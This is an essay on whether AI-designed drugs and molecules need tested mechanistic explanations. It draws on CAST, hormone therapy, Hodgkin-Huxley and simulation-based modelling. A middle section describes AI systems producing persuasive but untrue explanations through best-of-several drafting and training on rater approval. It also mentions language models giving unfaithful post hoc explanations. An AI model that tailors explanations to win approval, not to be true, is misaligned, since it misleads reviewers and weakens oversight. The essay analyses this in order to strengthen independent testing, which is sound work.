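Zittrain's example is aspirin, which he dates to 1897. He says an explanation came in 1995, followed by new leads on pain relievers. Pharmacologists usually credit John Vane, who showed in 1971 that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, so the date depends on how detailed an explanation one wants. The example shows that finding a mechanism is worth the effort, but it doesn't show that people should have waited for one before using aspirin.

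### Intellectual debt

According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has an unknown mechanism of action. Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for using an answer before knowing why it is right and putting off the explanation. People sometimes find the explanation soon, sometimes after a century, and sometimes never.

He adapts the term from technical debt, which engineers build up when they patch a system quickly and leave it harder to understand and change. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and the bank took days to work out what had gone wrong.

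Zittrain claims that machine learning spreads the use of unexplained answers from drug discovery to many other fields, where those answers will feed into one another. Relying on one such answer may be sensible, but relying on many can cause trouble that no single user sees. His example is a used book about flies, which two sellers on Amazon had priced by formula. Seller A always charged 99.83% of B's price, and B always charged 127.059% of A's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, which was roughly the price when the biologist Michael Eisen heard about it.

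The example doesn't quite fit the argument, because the trouble arose even though both pricing rules were simple. But Eisen could diagnose it in a few days because the rules were easy to work out. Two opaque pricing models could have produced the same spiral without anyone being able to say why.

Jeannot describes a case in which one AI model, or several with the same training data, proposes hypotheses, designs the experiments and checks the results. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors let only 1% through, but two checks with the same blind spot let through the full 10%. If a later model trains on the published results, the surviving errors become assumptions behind its proposals. A mechanism helps here only if somebody outside this process tests it, because an explanation from the same model would share the blind spot.

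Zittrain accepts the use of unexplained answers. He says only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and nobody need worry about the theory behind an AI-generated pizza recipe. He wants a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers could see which explanations to look for first. He also wants copies of otherwise hidden data and algorithms held in escrow once the public depends on them.

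Zittrain's comparison with debt is imperfect because a borrower knows how much is due and when, while nobody knows what problems, if any, will result from not having an explanation of how modafinil works. His argument is therefore a much stronger reason to keep track of unexplained results than to consider any particular one unsafe.

### An evidence chain for a drug

Bertl and Sinno make the most detailed demand, in an article about drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. The article is an argument, with no experiment or working system to support it.

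AI systems for drug repurposing often work on a knowledge graph, a database in which each drug, protein, symptom or disease is a point and each recorded relation, such as "inhibits" or "causes", is a line between two points. Hetionet, an early example, combined 29 public databases into more than 47,000 points and 2.25 million lines. A neural network learns from the graph and scores possible new lines between drugs and diseases.

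A network can score well on past data by using shortcuts. For example, a much-studied drug has many lines, and the network may rank it highly for that reason alone. Bertl and Sinno also doubt the value of tools that list which features most influenced a score, since a feature can influence the score without having any part in how the drug works. They want each proposal to come with what they call a pharmacological evidence chain:

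drug → target → pathway → phenotype → clinical outcome

The target is the molecule the drug acts on, usually a protein. The pathway is the series of reactions in the cell that includes the target. The phenotype is an observable trait, such as a build-up of a protein in nerve cells, and the clinical outcome is what happens to the patient. Each arrow in the chain must run in the right causal direction and hold in the tissue the disease affects. The system would also attach known side effects and drug interactions.

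Bertl and Sinno would assess four things about each chain:

1. Mechanistic coherence is whether the chain makes biological sense. Experts check that the relations run the right way and that, for instance, the target is present in the diseased tissue.
2. Uncertainty is how doubtful the prediction and each separate link are. A chain with one shaky link should look different to the user from a chain with none.
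3. Robustness is whether the same chain comes back after small changes, such as removing poorly supported lines, using another version of the graph or retraining the network from a different random start.
4. Provenance is where each link came from: which database or paper, what kind of evidence, and whether a person reviewed it.

They do not combine the four into a single score because the importance of each depends on the use, and they advise caution about any explanation that does badly on one of them.

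A team could carry out all four assessments without laboratory work, and a false chain could pass them if the published literature contained the same mistake. Bertl and Sinno also suggest using rules based on pharmacological knowledge to discard implausible chains, so a surviving chain's plausibility is weaker evidence that it is correct. The chain remains a supplied explanation until somebody tests its links, and doctors have acted on plausible mechanisms that turned out to be false.

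### Testing the chain for sildenafil

Bertl and Sinno's detailed scenarios are hypothetical, but the two also mention a real candidate, sildenafil for Alzheimer's disease. A search based on biological networks identified it, and patient records and experiments on cells grown from stem cells later supported the idea. One possible mechanism involves tau, a protein that builds up in an abnormal form in the brains of people with the disease.

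| Link | Claim | Experiment | Result that would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug → target | Sildenafil blocks PDE5 in the brain | Add rising doses to the purified enzyme, then measure how much of the drug reaches the brain | Too little gets there to block the enzyme |
| Target → pathway | Blocking PDE5 raises cyclic GMP in nerve cells | Measure cyclic GMP with and without the drug, in normal nerve cells and in cells without the PDE5 gene | No rise, or the same rise in cells that lack the enzyme |
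| Pathway → phenotype | Extra cyclic GMP reduces abnormal tau | Give the drug to nerve cells grown from patients, with and without a second substance that stops cyclic GMP from acting | Tau does not fall, or falls just as much when cyclic GMP cannot act |
| Phenotype → clinical outcome | Less abnormal tau slows memory loss | Run a randomised trial that measures both tau and memory | Tau falls, but memory declines as fast as on placebo |

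Pharmacologists know that sildenafil blocks PDE5 and that this raises cyclic GMP in blood vessels. They are less certain that it happens enough in the brain, and the last two links are conjectures. The patient records allow a comparison between people who took sildenafil and people who did not, which connects the first item in the chain to the last without testing the links between them. The comparison could also mislead if people who take sildenafil are healthier to begin with.

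A drug can also work when its proposed mechanism is wrong, as it would if memory improved in the trial but tau stayed the same. Testing the steps of the mechanism is therefore separate from testing the drug, and only a trial shows whether the drug helps patients.

A chain holds only if every link holds. If four links are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

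or about 66%. For the whole chain to be 90% likely, each link would have to be about 97% likely. With invented figures closer to the sildenafil case, say 95% for each of the first two links, 50% for the third and 30% for the fourth, the chain has about a 14% chance of being right throughout.

Real links are often not independent, because two of them may rest on the same data or the same mistaken assumption. With each link still at 90%, the chain would hold 90% of the time if the links always failed together, and 60% of the time if no two ever did. The 66% for independent links is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

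An expert who reads the four-step explanation one step at a time may reasonably believe each step and still miss the one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. Adding a fifth step makes the explanation look more thorough but lowers the chance that all of it is true.

The drug could also work in some other way, so its chance of working is higher than the 66% chance that the chain is right. If it had a 20% chance of working when the chain is wrong, its overall chance would be 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 73%.

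Writing out the links mainly helps a team see which one to test first. In another of Bertl and Sinno's scenarios, a system proposes a compound for a disease that scars tissue, and one link in the chain rests on little evidence. The researchers could test that link before they pay for animal studies. For sildenafil, the third link is a good one to test first because it is doubtful and takes far less work to test than the fourth.

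### What Bertl and Sinno concede

Bertl and Sinno say that explanation complements experiment but does not replace it, and that the final test of a drug is always empirical. They treat halicin, which a neural network identified without a mechanism, as a counterexample to any strict rule requiring one. They think a strong statistical signal can be enough in early exploration, but they ask for a mechanism when the prediction will guide expensive experiments, safety decisions or submissions to regulators.

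That rule is sensible but much weaker than requiring a mechanism with each design. Bertl and Sinno also have no evidence yet that it would help. They call for studies comparing teams that use evidence chains with teams that use accuracy alone, to see whether the chains lead to more successful experiments or better safety decisions.

Bertl and Sinno's appeal to regulators is less convincing. They cite joint principles for using AI in drug development, which the European Medicines Agency and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration published in January 2026. They say the principles call for clear information about a model's behaviour, uncertainty and limitations, and that predictions without a mechanism "fail this requirement by design". But a company could give that information by reporting how often its model is right, on which kinds of drugs and with what uncertainty, without knowing why the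 drugs work.

### Results that people cannot read

In *The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries that AI systems may make discoveries in terms people cannot follow. He separates this from the difficulty of understanding how neural networks work, because even a system whose workings we could fully read might express its results in concepts that match none of ours.

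Carter expects AI systems for science to follow the same course as chess programs. In the 1990s the best players could still win games against the best programs, and in a 2005 tournament two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. After DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017, he says, a human partner added nothing. Players now trust moves they cannot explain. He thinks AI systems for science may also develop their own conventions as they exchange results with one another.

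He fears most that discoveries will be wasted, because he argues that people cannot turn discoveries they cannot interpret into treatments, materials or policies. He does not want to slow the research down. He proposes new archives for AI-generated findings, systems built to explain findings rather than make them, and studies of how AI systems' concepts drift away from human ones.

Carter's example of metformin, a diabetes drug, counts against the stronger version of his claim. Millions of people have taken it over about 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors needed to know what to make, how much to give and what it did to patients, and all of that was readable. He replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not. That is a good reason to require readable instructions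 and test results, but a weaker reason to require a mechanism, because people could run the same trials on a drug proposed by an AI system.

An opaque system is also unusually easy to trust in chess, because a game ends within hours, everybody agrees who won, and a bad move harms nobody. A drug that causes cancer after twenty years is much harder to catch by tracking outcomes.

### Understanding as an aim of science

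In *After science*, Evans and Duede describe how people's control over nature could begin to outpace their understanding of it. (Duede also defended opaque systems as sources of hunches.) Some authors think this would be a loss even if the control were perfect.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, an October 2026 preprint, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They say people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would have lost something science exists to provide, which they call durable collective human understanding. This is a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, spread across its members and passed on to new ones. Members of such a community can explain a claim, challenge it and, if necessary, reject it, and they keep the skills to carry on without any particular AI system.

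Supporters of requiring a mechanism give three reasons for wanting to understand how a design works. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems they rely on. Finally, a society can govern itself only if its members can contest what it acts on.

The obvious objection is that reliability is enough. Nearly all scientists depend on work they could not check themselves. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) discusses the common view that this is acceptable because scientists trust colleagues who can answer for their work. With a deep neural network, there may be no one to trust in this way, because there may be no one who understands everything it has learned from its training data. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample.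 Scientists can rely on the network without trusting it as they would a colleague, provided they have good empirical evidence that it is reliable for the task and trustworthy researchers tested it properly.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists depend on a human expert, someone still understands the result, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When nobody understands an AI system's result, the whole community lacks that understanding. They accept that reliability may suffice for knowledge but hold that understanding is a separate aim of science.

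Heidari and Mohseni defend understanding as an aim with this reply, but they concede most of Ortmann's point. A chemist deciding whether to use a molecule needs to know that it works, and they do not claim that reliability is insufficient for that. Their stronger reply is the practical one, that a system that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in a new field, and confirming that it does requires a check independent of the system.

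If everyone could be sure that an AI system was right, understanding would no longer be needed as a safeguard, but people might still value it as an end in itself. Mathematics comes close to this situation. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Once a program accepts a proof, and people have confirmed that the formal statement means what they intended, there is hardly any error left for understanding to guard against. Many mathematicians would still want to know why the theorem is true, because they regard that as the point of proving it. But no program can certify that a drug is safe for every patient, so knowing how the drug works still has practical value.

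Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment that has passed clinical trials, but the scientific record would label it "verified" and not yet "understood". Any paper that relied on such a finding would have to say so. Scientists would look for explanations first where a failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, or where many other findings depended on the result. Valuing understanding for its own sake therefore justifies funding research after a design has passed its tests, but it gives no reason to distrust the design in the meantime, so a demand for a mechanism beforehand has to rest on the practical arguments.

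Heidari and Mohseni admit that paying to explain results that already work leaves less money for finding new ones. The Transmitter doubts that the public would pay for understanding alone. The two main U.S. science agencies together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, which The Transmitter attributes to people expecting useful results from science. Heidari and Mohseni could answer that being able to question a drug or a policy is itself useful to the public. That answer is strongest for results that affect many people and are hard to undo, and fairly weak for a molecule that has just been tested in a dish.

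## The case that a supplied explanation only moves the trust

Critics of the demand for mechanisms say that it only moves trust from one untested output to another. A chemist who won't rely on the score of 0.94 alone can ask the system for a mechanism, and it will print a paragraph about a pocket in the enzyme and the amino acid that the molecule binds. But the paragraph comes from the same network and training data as the score, and nobody has tested it either, so the chemist still needs a reason to believe it.

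Asking the system to check its own reasoning doesn't help much, because a model criticising its own answer draws the criticism from the same probability distribution as the answer (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*).

The problem may get worse if developers reward a system for explanations that people like. Developers commonly train language models partly on people's ratings, and a rater can tell whether a paragraph about an enzyme is clear and plausible much more easily than whether it is true. In the earlier invented example, the explanations convinced reviewers for 90% of the working molecules and 30% of the failures. Suppose the system now drafts five explanations for each molecule and shows the most convincing one. If each draft independently has the same chance of convincing the reviewers as before, the chance that a failing molecule gets at least one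 convincing draft is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A working molecule almost always gets an explanation that passes review. Reviewers would pass about 835 of the 1,000 molecules instead of 312, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.2. This could happen without anyone intending it and without any draft being worse than before. Training on approval could have a similar effect by favouring whatever persuades raters, though this arithmetic doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real systems.

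### Explaining the score

The chemist could use a standard tool, rather than the system's own explanation, to find out why the model gave the molecule a score of 0.94. Babic and colleagues criticise two of these tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model around a single case. SHAP uses a method from game theory to work out how much each feature of the molecule contributed to the score.

Suppose the model scores a molecule at 0.10 with neither a certain ring nor a nitro group, 0.30 with only the ring, 0.40 with only the nitro group, and 0.94 with both. Adding the ring raises the score by 0.20 if the nitro group is absent and by 0.54 if it is present, so the ring's share is the average, 0.37. The same calculation gives the nitro group 0.47. The two shares and the starting 0.10 add up to 0.94. But a chemist who reads that the nitro group contributed 0.47 might expect removing it to lower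 the score to 0.47, when the model would give 0.30. The shares don't show that 0.34 of the score appears only when both features are present.

Babic and colleagues describe the failure with a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what led someone to act, and a normative reason is what makes the act a good one. In their example, a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease donates blood to get it tested. His wish for a test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. They argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to give the model's motivating reason but don't, and that they don't reliably provide a good justification either. For the enzyme blocker, a justification would be evidence that it blocks the enzyme, which an account of the score doesn't provide.

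They also imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donated organs, which is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead to trust. It does show this, but it also supports their opponents, because people can see the flaw only if they can read the rule.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, ask how anyone could tell whether an explanation of a network is right. Usually there is no known correct answer to compare it with. In some of the studies they cite, the explanation methods LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. Another study examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network supposedly relied on. Most of the maps looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights. Schuster and Boge also cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner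 and Beam (2021) among their reasons for pessimism.

They propose two requirements. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones, and several methods should agree about the same case. They accept that methods could meet both requirements and still be wrong.

This is a strong objection to using LIME or SHAP as proof of why a model chose a molecule. It is weaker against a written explanation of the chemistry, which chemists can test on an altered enzyme. So an explanation merely moves the trust when nobody tests it or when it makes no testable claim.

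### How a design and its explanation come apart

A design can work even though the stated mechanism is false. In Vienna in 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had his colleagues wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. He thought the doctors' hands had been carrying decaying matter from corpses. He was right that their hands spread the disease, but the cause was bacteria. Many doctors rejected his findings. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that hospitals would have saved many mothers and babies by acting on the results without waiting for a theory. Still, the false mechanism could have misled people into accepting a wash that removed the matter and its smell but left the bacteria alive.

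A stated mechanism can also be correct without having led the model to the design. A network that ranks sildenafil highly only because it is a much-studied drug could still print the correct explanation that sildenafil blocks PDE5. Tests of the drug and of the mechanism might both succeed without revealing that the network favours much-studied drugs.

Finally, a design can fail for another reason even when much of its mechanism is real. The standard example is a group of heart drugs that predates these AI systems.

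| What has gone wrong | Example | Test of the design | Test of the stated mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is false | Semmelweis's hand-washing | Passes | Fails |
| The design fails for another reason | Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats | Fails | Passes for the steps that doctors had checked |
| The mechanism did not lead the model to the design | A network that picks a famous drug | May pass | Passes |

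### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to most of the body, may then contract before it has filled. According to Howick's account of the medical reasoning, quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these extra beats pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation. In fibrillation the chamber quivers instead of pumping, and the patient soon dies without treatment. Doctors also knew that heart attack survivors with extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death.

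Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress extra heartbeats by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the chain of reasoning: the patient swallows the drug, the body absorbs it and carries it to the heart, the drug changes the heart's electrical behaviour, extra beats become rarer, and fewer patients die suddenly. There was good evidence for every step except the last. Extra beats predicted death, but nobody had shown that suppressing them prevented it.

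A pilot study that finished in July 1986 compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. It was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record. It did show that doctors could recruit patients and adjust the doses, and the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute went ahead with a full trial.

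1. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to include 4,400 patients, according to another copy of the record from the Mayo Clinic. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.
2. Doctors openly gave each patient one or more of the drugs and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats stopped. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this stage by 30 March 1989, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%.
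3. Only those 1,727 went on to the main comparison. The investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Of these patients, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and 272 were in the comparison of moricizine with placebo.
4. The investigators then counted deaths.

In April 1989 the CAST investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because more were dying on the drugs than on placebo. In the preliminary count, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final totals as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743, after an average of ten months.

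| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. The largest difference was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

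The investigators tested moricizine further in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they tried to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, by recruiting sooner after the heart attack and requiring a weaker heart. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The long-term results showed no benefit either. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The investigators stopped this trial early too, in August 1991.

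The trial included only patients whose monitors had shown the drugs suppressing their extra beats, as expected from the mechanism. The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, but then suppressing them should have made no difference. Since more patients died on the drugs, the drugs must also have done harm in some way that the explanation left out. Howick and colleagues call this an unsuspected mechanism, and the investigators could not say what it was.

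Patients sometimes die after a heart attack, so a doctor who saw the extra beats disappear on these drugs and then lost one patient in twelve would have had little reason to blame the treatment. Only a comparison with patients on placebo revealed the harm.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also describes Holman's objection to the usual lesson of the case. Holman argues that the standard account leaves out the drug companies' financial interests, and that the case shows massive sponsorship bias but gives no sufficient reason to prefer statistical evidence to evidence about mechanisms. He may be right that money helped the reasoning spread, which would be another reason to have someone independent test an explanation when the people supplying it profit from its acceptance.

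### When reasoning from a mechanism deserves weight

Plausible mechanisms have misled doctors in other cases too. In *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, Aronson (2016) describes how Benjamin Spock, in his famous guide for parents, advised putting babies to sleep on their fronts because a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die. Parents did so until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Aronson thinks mechanisms can usefully suggest treatments, but that doctors should never act on them before testing whether the treatment works.

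Hormone replacement therapy had both a plausible mechanism and a good record. The theory was that oestrogen reduces fats in the blood, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, so it should protect women from heart disease. Howick describes a study that followed women for ten years or more and found lower overall mortality among the 2,656 who took hormones than among the 3,437 who did not. But in 2002 a randomised trial found more heart disease, stroke, dementia and breast cancer among women on the therapy. Some researchers think it still helps women in their fifties, though Howick says many others question this. In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which suggested that the two groups differed in ways unrelated to the hormones.

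Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, gives two reasons why mechanistic reasoning often goes wrong. People find a good story so convincing that they stop investigating, and their knowledge of the body is almost always incomplete, so a treatment may have effects the story leaves out. Howick adds that partial knowledge lends a treatment an "aura of acceptability", which leads doctors to use it more widely. He cites an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. The estimate depends heavily on how many patients were taking the drugs and how far the trial results applied to them.

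Howick defines reasoning from mechanisms as a chain of inference from a treatment to an outcome that matters to patients. He gives it weight if it meets two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under treatment. They must also take into account that these mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability. For example, 67 drugs sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

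Howick's example of reasoning that meets both conditions concerns radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and the mechanics of breathing imply that a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Researchers still ran a trial and found that breathing improved, and Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

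The goitre example is convincing, but it supports only a limited use of mechanisms. Clinical studies had already shown that the treatment worked on the goitre and was safe, so the mechanistic reasoning had to cover only one simple physical step. Howick's first condition is also hard to apply in advance, because people often learn that their knowledge was incomplete only when a treatment fails. In 1986, for example, many cardiologists would probably have said they understood how suppressing extra beats would save lives.

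An AI system's explanation will rarely meet these conditions for a new molecule. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* similarly distinguishes evidence for a mechanism from a "psychologically compelling" story about one. The system's explanation is only a story until somebody tests it, although it may help people decide what to test.

### What human scientists report

One objection to AI explanations is that they are post hoc and may be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers have found language models giving such explanations in experiments. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that an explanation should be judged by whether it lets colleagues assess a claim, find the points they disagree with and build on it. They argue that scientific explanations were never meant to be faithful reports of how a scientist thought, and that people can't reliably observe their own reasoning either.

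August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. Historians doubt the story, but the chemistry doesn't depend on it. The ring structure implied that replacing two of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with two identical atoms could give exactly three different compounds, and chemists found three.

The reply is a good answer to the complaint that an explanation is unfaithful, at least for a single molecule. If an experiment confirms that the enzyme blocker binds the amino acid named in the explanation, it doesn't matter that the model based its score on something else.

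But the reply makes an explanation's value depend on what other people do with it, and an untested explanation is no more trustworthy because scientists' accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. Kekulé's ring deserved acceptance because it made a prediction that could have failed. Scientists also have limited time, and a system that writes a mechanism for each of a million molecules will produce far more than they can examine.

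Singer and Garzino Demo would address part of this problem by having teams of differently built models argue with one another and using the record of their debate as the explanation. Such teams could catch errors that a single model would repeat. But models trained on the cardiology literature of 1986 would probably have agreed that the drugs would save lives, because that literature did not contain the fact they needed. They might have identified the last step as untested, as the trial's investigators did, but they could not have settled by debate whether it was true.

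## The case for asking for a model that can be run

A paragraph about an enzyme can be too vague for any experiment to contradict, and a debate between AI systems doesn't make it more precise. Some scientists would rather ask for a compact model, meaning a short program or a few equations that other people can run, change and try to break. When nobody can write one, they want researchers to extract what the neural network has learned in a form people can use.

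Take the sentence "It inhibits the enzyme by binding to it". The molecule might sit in the pocket where the enzyme's raw material normally goes, or it might attach elsewhere and switch the enzyme off. An equation has to commit to one or the other. If the molecule competes for the pocket, the enzyme works at speed

v = V·S / (S + K(1 + D/k))

If it attaches elsewhere and doesn't affect how the raw material binds, the speed is

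v = V·S / ((S + K)(1 + D/k))

V is the enzyme's top speed, S is the amount of raw material, K is the amount of raw material at which the enzyme, without the drug, runs at half its top speed, D is the dose, and k measures how tightly the molecule binds (smaller is tighter).

Suppose the chemists try many doses but always keep S equal to K. The pocket equation with k = 1 and the other equation with k = 2 give the same speed at every dose. In both, a dose of 2 halves the speed. But if the chemists raise S to nine times K, the same dose leaves the enzyme at 83% of its normal speed under the pocket equation and at 50% under the other. The sentence about inhibition is compatible with either result, and the difference matters inside a bacterium, where raw material can pile up behind a blocked enzyme and crowd out a competing molecule.

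Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue for explicit theories in physics generally. Early AI work in physics often used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. One such project recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold, predict very well without producing a formula. This shift from formulas to prediction without them reverses the order in which human physics developed. Shalyt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Mario Bunge's argument that a theory linking only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" for people to question or prove wrong. When such a predictor fails, its builders can only retrain it.

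A compact theory can also reach beyond the data behind it. James Clerk Maxwell replaced separate laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which implied the existence of waves that nobody had yet detected and that later became the basis for radio. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted them perfectly without ever leading anyone to radio. Maxwell's equations also outlived his original mechanism. Shalyt and colleagues note that he started from a mechanical picture of "molecular vortices", which physicists later discarded. This is a good reason to ask for the equations as well as the mechanism, though it also shows that correct equations don't prove the mechanism behind them.

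### Having an AI system write the simulator

*Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026) describes how AI systems are beginning to do this work. The three are researchers in Tübingen with grants from Anthropic, the AI company that published their article. According to a Russian news summary, *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* (2026), they divide scientific modelling into building a model, fitting it to data and interpreting the result.

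Their example is the nerve equations of Hodgkin and Huxley. Cambridge's computer was out of action, so Huxley did the calculations by hand, which took more than three weeks. An AI system could potentially do similar work in a few hours.

AI has made the most progress in fitting models. A modeller who has the equations but not the values of their constants can estimate those values with simulation-based inference.

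1. A computer picks values for the constants, runs the equations and stores the result. It repeats this with many different values, perhaps 100,000 times for the Hodgkin-Huxley model and millions of times for more complicated ones.
2. A neural network trains on the stored runs until it can work back from a simulated recording to the constants that produced it.
3. The modeller feeds in a real recording and within seconds gets a spread of values that could have produced it, some more probable than others.

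The spread is more useful than a single best answer, because different constants can match a recording equally well and still predict different results under other conditions. In the pocket equation, the dose that halves the enzyme's speed is k(1 + S/K). When S is 1, this dose is 20 whether k is 10 and K is 1, or k is 5 and K is one third. If the chemists raise S to 3, the first pair of constants gives 40 and the second gives 50.

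Macke and colleagues propose doing the same with the equations themselves. An AI agent receives the experimental data and a description of the system. It proposes several sets of equations, writes code for each, runs the simulations, compares them with the observations and revises. It penalizes models that need many extra constants. One common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion, under which an extra constant has to make the data at least √n times as probable, where n is the number of measurements, so ten times with 100 measurements. This criterion can't distinguish the two enzyme equations, because they have the same number of constants and fit equally well. Choosing between them requires a measurement at a different level of raw material.

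An agent that tries many models will also find some that fit by luck. If 100 wrong models each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test of fit, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The usual protection is to keep some experiments hidden from the agent until it has settled on a model.

Researchers have published several systems of this kind in the past two years, but *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* reports that the systems were tested mostly on problems whose answers scientists already knew. There is not yet enough evidence that they can explain new phenomena. A test on a known answer is especially weak for a language model, since the answer may be in its training text; for example, textbooks have printed the nerve equations for decades.

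Interpretation is the hardest stage to automate, and the nerve equations show why. The fourth power in Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium equation matched their picture of four charged particles. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel consists of four identical protein parts around a central pore. This match does not show that the equation had revealed the channel's structure, because the data allowed four parts but did not single out that number. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote in 1952 that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but that they had not thought the improvement worth the extra complication.

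Macke and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a set of models that all fit the data. Finding one correct description gets harder as systems grow, and the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, which researchers already use to model its visual system, has more than 100,000 neurons. If the models agree about the effect of an intervention, that prediction has better support. If they disagree, the disagreement points to the next experiment, as it does for the enzyme. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the models leave out the same thing. For example, both enzyme equations would fail in a bacterium that pumps the molecule out.

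A simulator, unlike an account in words, lets a sceptic remove a part and see what happens. Without the sodium term, the nerve equations produce no impulse. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels, and it stops the impulse in real nerve fibres, as the equations predict. A sceptic could make this prediction without the modellers' help, and it could have turned out false.

### Having an AI system write a recipe

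A design algorithm usually produces one design for one target, and people then have to figure out how it works. The physicist Mario Krenn's group has tried asking for a program that produces a family of designs instead.

*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) covers experiments that put several particles into a chosen joint quantum state, in which the results of measurements on different particles can be linked. Searching separately for a setup for each number of particles soon takes a lot of computation. Describing a joint state of n two-valued particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, which is 1,024 for ten particles and more than a million for twenty. In the paper, a language model writes code that generates the setup for each number of particles in a family of states. Some of these programs gave general constructions that physicists had not known. Once a program exists,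 producing a larger setup takes little computation.

A sceptic can run such a program at sizes that played no part in finding it, and calculate whether each setup would produce the intended state. That is a much stronger test than reading an explanation of a single setup, but it can still mislead a sceptic who stops too early. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A one-line program that doubles the number with each added point is readable and correct in all five cases, but six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

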